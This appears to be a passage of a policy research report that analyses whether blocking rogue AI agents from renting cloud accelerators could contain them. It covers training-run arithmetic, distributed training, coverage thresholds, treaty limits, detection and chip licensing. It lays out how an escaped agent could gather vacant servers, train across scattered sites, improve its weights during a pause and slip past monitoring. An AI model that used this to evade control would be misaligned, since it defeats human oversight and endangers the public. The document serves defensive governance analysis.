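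The run uses 11 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems and takes about 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Each system has 72 GPUs, for a total of 792. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts each GPU as 2.53 H100s, so Marin is using about 2,000 H100-equivalents. Renting the GPUs for 90 days would cost about $16 million at the late November price of a B200, a similar chip.

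In the standard case, 99% coverage leaves five times as many accelerators as Marin uses. The agent might find 995 of them vacant, which is about half as many as Marin uses. So the number of accelerators left would not by itself rule out training a large new model.

### The arithmetic of a training run

The time a training run takes is

time = total operations / (number of accelerators × useful operations per second)

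The table applies this to three sizes of run, assuming each H100 performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. The smallest is Marin's. The largest is 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, which Epoch AI estimated a one-gigawatt data centre could perform, and it would still have been a leading run in late 2025.

| Accelerators | 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations |
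|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78 days | 7.9 years | 238 years |
| 10,000 | 8 days | 290 days | 24 years |
| 150,000 | 13 hours | 19 days | 1.6 years |
| 870,000 | 2 hours | 3 days | 100 days |

The agent could find roughly 1,000 accelerators vacant, and the whole standard residual is 10,000. Half of the xAI data centre that Anthropic rents is 150,000 accelerators, and OpenAI had about 870,000 for research and training at the end of 2025.

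Marin's run suggests the assumed rate is generous. If 2,000 H100-equivalents take 90 days to do 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, each does about 1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, less than half the rate in the table. Sparse models like Marin's are hard to train efficiently because the accelerators spend much of their time sending tokens to the right experts. At Marin's rate, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on 10,000 accelerators would take about 22 months, and the 995 vacant accelerators would take six months to train a model like Marin's. Both calculations assume the accelerators are in one place with fast links between them.

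### Training on scattered servers

The accelerators that a blockade leaves are unlikely to be in one place. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agora* that this matters because data moves much more slowly between sites than within a data centre. Links between accelerators in the same server carry hundreds of gigabytes a second, and links between servers in a data centre carry tens of gigabytes. An ordinary internet connection carries hundreds of megabits a second, about a thousand times less than the links between servers.

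In the usual method of training, many copies of the model each process different text. They then exchange their corrections to the weights, and all apply the same combined update before continuing. The corrections take up about as much space as the model itself. Epoch AI calculates that for a model with 671 billion parameters, each exchange over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second would take eight days, and the whole run 5,000 years. A rented server would have a faster connection, but even at 1 gigabyte a second, the speed in Wijk's calculation, the exchanges alone would take 40 years.

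Because the run waits for every machine, a single failure can also stop it. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted it 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, according to Avraham and colleagues. Meta could replace a broken machine and restart from a saved copy. Rogue agents would also lose servers whenever a provider discovered them.

Developers have found ways around much of this. In one approach, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging compressed corrections. In another, each machine holds a few layers of the model and passes compressed results to the next. The table compares the main training runs over the internet with Marin's. Operations for every run except Marin's are calculated at six per weight per token.

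| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Hardware | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 servers with eight B200s each | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 single A100s | 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Marin, for comparison | 535 billion (23 billion in use) | 18 trillion | 792 GPUs in a rented cluster | 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

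Covenant-72B is the largest completed run, and its servers spent 94.5% of the time computing. They trained separately for 20 minutes at a time, then spent 70 seconds exchanging corrections compressed more than 146-fold. At least 70 participants joined and left during the run. Lidin and colleagues report scores close to those of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024 but might find old-fashioned in 2026.

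Pluralis-8B is closer to what an agent could do with very poor hardware. Each machine held one of seven slices of the model, so a gaming graphics card was enough to take part. For the same amount of computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as H100s in a data centre would have. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run without stopping it. A population of agents would need that kind of tolerance if providers kept taking away its servers.

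Orion-100B had the most parameters of the three, but it was a demonstration that its developers stopped after two days to save money. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the model trained at about 65% of data-centre speed and processed about 9,000 tokens a second. At that speed, reaching Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens would take nearly four years. Cruz also points out that the method behind Covenant-72B requires every participant to have enough memory for the whole model. Scattered H100 servers could have trained Covenant-72B that way only by moving some of the data out of the accelerators' memory.

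Training copies of a model at separate sites also wastes computation, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute, and extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute. By the same extrapolation, 25 sites with 400 accelerators each would need 1.9 times as much. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on the standard residual would then take 18 months instead of 290 days. If the residual consisted of 1,250 separate servers, the run would take more than three years, and the model would have to be small enough to train on one server.

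Distance alone slows training very little if the links between sites are good. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart and kept over 96% of the speed it had achieved with the same number of GPUs in a single data centre. An agent that rented clusters at two or three well-connected providers might lose little speed. The difficulty would be finding several hundred vacant accelerators at each provider.

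### What the laboratories have

An agent trying to stay ahead of other AI systems would be competing with companies that have far more hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI used about half of that, or 870,000, for research and training. The standard residual of 10,000 is about 1% of that half, and the 995 vacant accelerators are about 0.1%. In a year, the residual could do as much computation as OpenAI's research and training hardware does in four days.

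The estimate for OpenAI is one of the more reliable ones. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from that figure using the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives almost the same number, 1.64 million chips.

The gap has probably grown since. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI found signs in May that it would quadruple again in 2026. If it did, and if half still went to research and training, the standard residual would now equal about 0.3% of that half.

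Laboratories also need much more compute than it takes to train their finished models. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and training compute went to experiments, not to the final training runs. Marin's staff, by contrast, prepared for their large run by training four small models with about 1% of its compute. These revealed an instability, which the staff fixed before starting the large run. They had also trained several earlier models, using around 10<sup>23</sup> operations each. But Marin could rely on much published research. An agent could do the same if it only wanted a model like the existing ones, but to get ahead of the laboratories it would have to discover things they had not.

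### Whether labour can replace compute

An agent could perhaps make up for its lack of hardware by designing better experiments, running them on smaller models, and dropping the unpromising ones early. How far such methods can substitute for more chips is also the central question in the debate about a software intelligence explosion. In such an explosion, AI systems would speed up AI research so much that progress would keep accelerating even with a fixed number of chips.

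Economists use the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If *σ* is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for missing compute. If it is below 1, extra labour can raise research output only up to a limit set by the amount of compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. The more a company responded by buying compute instead of hiring, the higher *σ* must have been.

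This gave a *σ* of 2.58, which suggests that labour can replace compute quite easily. But models also grew much larger over the period, and researchers may need experiments on models nearly as large as the best ones. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of such experiments a company could run, *σ* was −0.10. *σ* cannot be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A *σ* of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

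Suppose, for example, that labour and compute are equally important and that an agent has 1% of a laboratory's compute. If *σ* is 2.58, the agent can match the laboratory's research output with about three times as much labour as the laboratory. If *σ* is zero, no amount of labour will raise the agent's output above 1% of the laboratory's.

The evidence, 27 yearly observations from four companies, doesn't settle which estimate is right. To estimate the number of experiments, Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, a ratio reported only for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the second estimate especially uncertain, because it depends on how the number of experiments changed.

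Even the higher estimate is less encouraging for a rogue agent than it looks, because the agent's labour also runs on accelerators. With 12 copies of Kimi K3 on each B300 server, the standard residual could run about 6,700 copies if it did nothing else. The research half of OpenAI's compute could run 580,000. Greenblatt was right that rogue agents would have more skilled labour than any human organisation of their size, but a laboratory can have roughly a hundred times as much. The agent is therefore unlikely to have three times a laboratory's labour unless the laboratory chooses not to use its own models.

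In the model in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI research accelerates by itself only if two things improve fast enough. AI systems have to take over the tasks that still need people, and they have to do more research with each unit of compute. Each has a rate of return, which must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

The return for efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates these at 0.92 and 0.86 a year on a logarithmic scale, so the return is 1.07, barely above the threshold. The return for taking over tasks is 3.45, based largely on how quickly AI systems have become able to complete longer tasks. Both estimates are very uncertain. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability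 of an explosion.

Tadepalli collects other researchers' estimates of the return on software research, which also fall on both sides of the threshold. Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated it at 0.83 using data from computer chess, Davidson and Houlden (2025) at 1.2 using computer vision, and Ho and Whitfill (2025) at 1.89 for language models.

The dispute over experiments remains unresolved, because Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out the compute their experiments need. If experiments are the main limit on progress, as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies, an intelligence explosion is less likely than the simulations suggest.

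In Tadepalli's model, people do the tasks that AI systems can't, and no amount of work on other tasks can make up for one that nobody does. An agent without human colleagues would therefore make no progress until it could do every essential task itself or hire someone who could.

In the model, a small research effort also starts slowly, even when the conditions for an explosion hold. The pace of progress depends on research output raised to a power *λ* of at most 1, to account for researchers duplicating each other's work. With 1% of a laboratory's output, an agent would progress at 1% of the laboratory's pace if *λ* is 1, or 10% if *λ* is 0.5, an assumed value. If the laboratory's methods became 2.5 times as efficient in a year, roughly the historical rate that Tadepalli uses, the agent's would become 1% to 10% more efficient over the same period. The agent could still eventually set off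 its own explosion, but the laboratory would have had one much earlier.

### Whether a rogue agent has to keep up

Ngo's argument that rogue agents would fall behind is therefore strong if the laboratories keep going at full speed, but much weaker if they stop. Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet were about a thousand times smaller than the leading laboratories' runs, but were growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the laboratories. The internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued, or in a little over two if the laboratories' runs stopped growing.

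Epoch AI doubts that volunteer networks can find enough hardware to keep growing that fast. An agent under a blockade would have even more trouble. On the standard residual, it would need 24 years to repeat a training run of 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, so it could not rebuild a leading model from scratch even during a long pause. But an escaped model does not need to, because it already has its weights. It could use the pause to improve them through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A pause of several years would give it time for many attempts, while the models available to everyone else stayed the same.

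If the laboratories don't pause, an agent can improve without doing any training by switching to each new open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about three months after a closed model first reached the same score, and an agent that kept switching would stay roughly that far behind the best closed models. Downloading K3's files takes 26 minutes at 1 gigabyte a second. The agent would need only enough accelerators to run the new model, though that number may rise as models grow.

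Switching to a newly released model is risky for an agent with goals of its own, because the new model may not share them, even after fine-tuning. The agent would also depend on companies continuing to publish their weights. A pause that covered open-weight developers as well as the laboratories would end this supply, so the agent could not count on having new models to download while the laboratories were paused.

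The argument also matters less if an agent can do serious harm without keeping up. The 995 vacant accelerators could run about 660 copies of K3, nearly as many as the 700 agents that together attacked Hugging Face in July. Those agents used a stronger model, but to break into a poorly defended company, attackers only need a model that is better than that company's defences. Newer models can help defenders find and repair weaknesses first, but only at organisations that use them and install the repairs.

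## How much coverage is needed for each aim

How much of the market a blockade has to cover depends on what its organisers want to stop. If an agent needs *G* accelerators for some purpose and checks never fail, the residual formula gives the coverage that leaves it short:

*c* > 1 − *G*/*N*

The table applies this to the standard case of a million rentable accelerators, all H100s.

| Accelerators needed (*G*) | Coverage must exceed | What they support |
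|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.9992% | One agent, on a model with about a trillion parameters at 4 bits |
| 160 | 99.984% | One installation of Wijk's ten-terabyte model |
| 2,000 | 99.8% | A training run like Marin's in about three months |
| 10,000 | 99% | A population on 1,250 servers, or a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 290 days |
| 100,000 | 90% | A training run of 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 2.4 years |

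To stop an agent that fits on one server, the organisers can leave no more than seven accelerators uncovered in the whole market. Overlooking a single provider would defeat this aim, because even the 125 smallest providers average about 400 accelerators each.

The aim in the last row is much easier to meet. The 84 largest providers hold 95% of the market, so organisers could pass 90% coverage without signing up all 84. An agent that wanted as much research hardware as OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would need 870,000 accelerators, and any coverage above 13% would keep it from getting that many.

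### Allowing for failed checks and vacancy

The agent can use only vacant accelerators, which lowers the coverage that defenders need, but failed checks raise it. In the row for 160 accelerators, if 5% of accelerators are vacant, as before, the agent finds enough only if the residual is at least 3,200. With perfect checks, 99.68% coverage would therefore be enough to stop it, instead of 99.984%. But if participants' checks miss 1%, also as before, even full coverage leaves 500 vacant accelerators, more than the agent needs. Full coverage would stop the agent only if the miss rate were below 0.32%. At a miss rate of 0.1%, the blockade would have to cover 99.78%.

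For an agent that needs 10,000 accelerators, the same two assumptions lower the required coverage from 99% to about 81%. But defenders can't rely on the lower figure for long, because an agent that keeps what it rents can collect more accelerators as other customers' contracts end.

### How the requirements move

The market is growing, so a blockade with constant coverage leaves more accelerators every year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. If the rentable stock grew as fast, 99% coverage would leave 33,000 accelerators after one year and 109,000 after two. To keep that number at 10,000, organisers would have to cut the uncovered share from 1% to 0.3% after one year and 0.09% after two.

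Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At 2.5-fold, the uncovered share would have to fall to 0.4% and then, a year later, to 0.16%. But these figures measure arithmetic speed, and the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the past year. At that rate, organisers would have to cut the uncovered share to 0.22% and then 0.05% to stop it from supporting more copies each year. Nobody has published a growth rate for rentable computing power, which may be growing more slowly because AI developers rent so much new hardware on long contracts.

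Growth adds to the residual only if providers outside the blockade get some of the new chips. If participants bought all of them, the residual would stay at 10,000 and coverage would rise to 99.7% within a year without any new agreements. Governments may be able to influence where new chips go, because few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. They think governments could track every new accelerator from the factory to the data centre, and could halt production if tracking failed.

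The computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold a year, according to an estimate cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Epoch AI gives the same rate for the cost of developing such a model. If the computation needed falls threefold a year while the market grows 3.3-fold, the share of the market that a blockade can leave uncovered falls about tenfold a year. A blockade that needs 99% coverage today would need 99.9% next year and 99.99% the year after.

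Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress. They worry that another such jump could undermine a limit on hardware with little warning.

The amount of hardware needed to run a finished model is probably falling too. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Some of that comes from better chips and lower prices, so the amount of hardware has fallen less. Once a useful model fits on a single accelerator, a blockade needs more than 99.9999% coverage to stop it from running, and soon afterwards the model may fit on a gaming computer that no provider controls. The same servers can also run more dangerous models over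 time. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight model for cyberattack and defence in October was about as capable as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier.

An agent that wants to keep up with the laboratories would instead need a growing share of the market, because the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the market. An agent that needed 100,000 accelerators for such a run today would need 500,000 next year, when the market would have 3.3 million.

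| Aim | Coverage now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the residual at 10,000, market growing 2.5-fold | 99% | 99.6% | 99.84% |
| Hold the residual at 10,000, market growing 3.3-fold | 99% | 99.7% | 99.91% |
| Prevent training to a fixed ability, market growing 3.3-fold | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| Prevent training runs that keep pace with the laboratories', market growing 3.3-fold | 90% | 85% | 77% |

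Over time, a blockade can therefore hold rogue agents further behind the laboratories but become less able to keep them below any fixed level of danger. Which aim matters more depends on whether defences improve as fast as the best models do.

### Proposed thresholds for small clusters

Several proposals for governing AI would require someone to keep track of any group of chips above a certain size. One of the lowest thresholds comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft treaty would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the ban would affect few private individuals.

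The treaty's definitions also appear in *Article II*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, have links of more than 25 gigabits a second between machines, or work together over a network. Three H100 servers in one building would exceed the limit, but two would not. The book itself suggests a limit half as large.

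Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s mainly with training in mind. They calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would take 7.3 days to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the level above which the treaty would require approval and monitoring. Reaching 10<sup>24</sup> operations, above which it would ban training, would take two years. They also considered how small a cluster the authorities could find. They expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to locate, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

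The limit would block some ways of running a strong model but allow others. Kimi K3 needs 32 H100s or one server of eight B300s, both above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, but it also runs on sixteen H200s, which count as exactly 16 and would be allowed. A single H100 server running a smaller model would be allowed too. A population of AI copies with one such server in each of a thousand buildings might also escape the limit if the copies worked separately.

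Even above the limit, the treaty might not stop a rogue agent. Monitored data centres could keep running existing models, and inspectors would first try to tell whether chips were training a model or only running one. An agent running K3 on rented servers would get past the inspectors unless someone also checked who the customer was. Scher and colleagues say that controlling inference as well would take more invasive measures.

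President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a much higher threshold. It introduced reporting requirements for cloud providers with clusters above 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second and links of 100 gigabits a second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Reaching that speed takes about 50,000 H100s if the operations are 8-bit, or 100,000 if they are 16-bit. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that providers can report such clusters, though nobody tested how accurate their reports would be if a customer tried to deceive them.

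The practical limit of satellite detection falls between these two. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones.

| Threshold | H100-equivalents | Smallest need it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| The book's suggestion | More than 8 | Kimi K3 on any of the usual hardware |
| MIRI's draft treaty | More than 16 | Kimi K3 on one B300 server or four H100 servers |
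| Satellite detection | About 10,000 | A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in one place |
| 2023 American order | 50,000 to 100,000 | A training run close to the leading laboratories' |

Other proposals apply to customers instead of clusters. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would bar cloud providers from supplying compute above a set threshold to unverified customers. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, suggests auditing customers whose use passes a threshold. Tan mentions a Shanghai start-up that rented about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia, or roughly 5,800 H100-equivalents. Tan considers this enough to fine-tune a leading model but far too little to train a new one. A threshold above that customer's use would also be above every need in the first three rows of the coverage table.

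Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about five next year and to one after two and a half years. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. At the same rate, a PC could do the work of today's 16 H100s in three and a half to five years, even if PCs did not improve. This is one reason Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research on AI algorithms, which they admit is controversial.

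Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals to see which part of enforcement would become technically infeasible first as thresholds fell. They conclude that it would be finding hidden data centres, and that governments could still track new chips and supervise known data centres. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million chips to their owners, but even that may not reveal where the chips are.

### What incomplete coverage still buys

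A blockade that can't keep one agent from running can still limit the size of a population of agents. Each tenfold cut in the share of compute left uncovered lowers the population's maximum size tenfold, even if the copies know which providers the blockade doesn't cover. Higher rents and repeated refusals would also slow the population's growth.

Investigators would also have fewer places to watch. If examining each server took an hour (an assumed figure), one person would need about 70 years to examine all 125,000 servers in the standard market, but less than a year to examine the 1,250 outside a 99% blockade. However, the owners of those 1,250 servers have already declined to cooperate and might not let investigators in. Failed checks would also leave some of the agent's copies among the participants' 990,000 accelerators, where investigators would not be concentrating their search.

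An agent content with one server would hardly notice a 99% blockade, except that it might have trouble finding another server after losing one.

### The cost to lawful customers

Participants would refuse some honest customers. If these customers accounted for 1% of participants' business, as assumed earlier, participants would lose about $240 million a year in rent at the mid-October transaction price. They would also pay for the checks. Many of the honest customers they refused would probably be small or foreign companies that could not easily prove who they were.

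The rarer rogue agents are, the more false alarms a detection system raises for each server it correctly flags. Suppose ten servers in the standard market belong to a rogue agent, and the system flags all ten but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would wrongly flag about 1,250 servers, or 125 for each one that belongs to the agent. Switching off every flagged server at once would do more damage to the providers' customers than to the agent, but investigating first would give the agent more time to copy itself.

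Strict rules could reduce coverage by driving providers away. Tan describes a similar risk in American proposals to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. Providers would have to do most of the work of checking customers, and foreign data centres might respond by buying Chinese chips that came with fewer obligations. Tan also expects objections from countries that would lose revenue and have American rules imposed on their territory. Each provider that left a blockade would add its entire capacity to the residual, which could outweigh a small improvement in the other providers' checks.

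### Faster removal

Providers could instead work harder to find and remove agents that have already rented servers. In the earlier example, recruiting a dozen or so small providers of average size would raise coverage from 99% to 99.5% and halve the informed population of 1,200 servers. To halve it through removal, defenders would have to cut the average life of a server from 50 days to about four. Raising coverage looks like the easier way to shrink a population, but cutting the average life to under two days would eliminate it at any level of coverage.

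Removal that fast depends on detection, which is unreliable even inside the AI laboratories. Axios reports that OpenAI is working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases, and that the company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before July's break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed half of them all ten times and caught only eight every time.

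Cloud providers usually know less than a laboratory about what their machines are doing. According to Tan, they could monitor customers' workloads but generally say they don't, partly for privacy. Some of the data they already keep for billing would help with monitoring. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, though nobody has systematically tested them on customers who try to disguise their work. A rogue agent that only ran a model would be harder to pick out, because many honest customers do the same.

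Governments don't appear ready to coordinate removal either. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at the research organisation RAND in which participants played senior American security officials. They first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin, then learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. Many thought current capabilities were inadequate, and they wanted a plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. The exercises show little about how well officials would handle ten rogue servers, because they began after the agents had spread around the world. But participants also noted that the government would depend on network owners for information, which would also be true in a small outbreak.

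### Controls built into chips

A blockade relies on every provider to refuse the agent. Some of the rules could be built into chips, but the mechanisms closest to use would only report a chip's location. The proposed Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that advanced chips remain in authorised locations. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated one method on H100s, using signal delays. In July, Senator Jim Banks' office carried a report, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), that the measure would go into the Senate's annual defence bill. Verified locations would help organisers find providers outside the blockade, but would not reveal who was renting the chips.

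The act would not give anyone a way to switch chips off remotely. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch. The fund supports the bill but, like Nvidia, opposes kill switches.

A stronger control would make each chip stop working unless it had a current licence. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed this in 2024. Ansari describes one design with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip that each check the licence and count down an allowance of computation. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. If a provider stayed outside the blockade by renting to unverified customers, the authorities could stop its chips by declining to renew their licences.

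Nobody has built a working prototype of this kind of control, according to research that Ansari cites. Ansari reports estimates that developing it would take 18 months to four years, and that getting it into enough chips would take another four years. If development took two years and the standard market kept growing 2.5-fold a year, 6.25 million rentable accelerators would lack the control when the first licensed chips appeared. Four years later, those accelerators would make up less than 3% of the market, but most might still work, and an agent would need only a few. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to locate existing chips as well as new ones, and hope that owners could retrofit tracked chips within one or two years. Even with a licence on every chip, an owner could rent to an agent by mistake, so the miss rate would matter as much as before.
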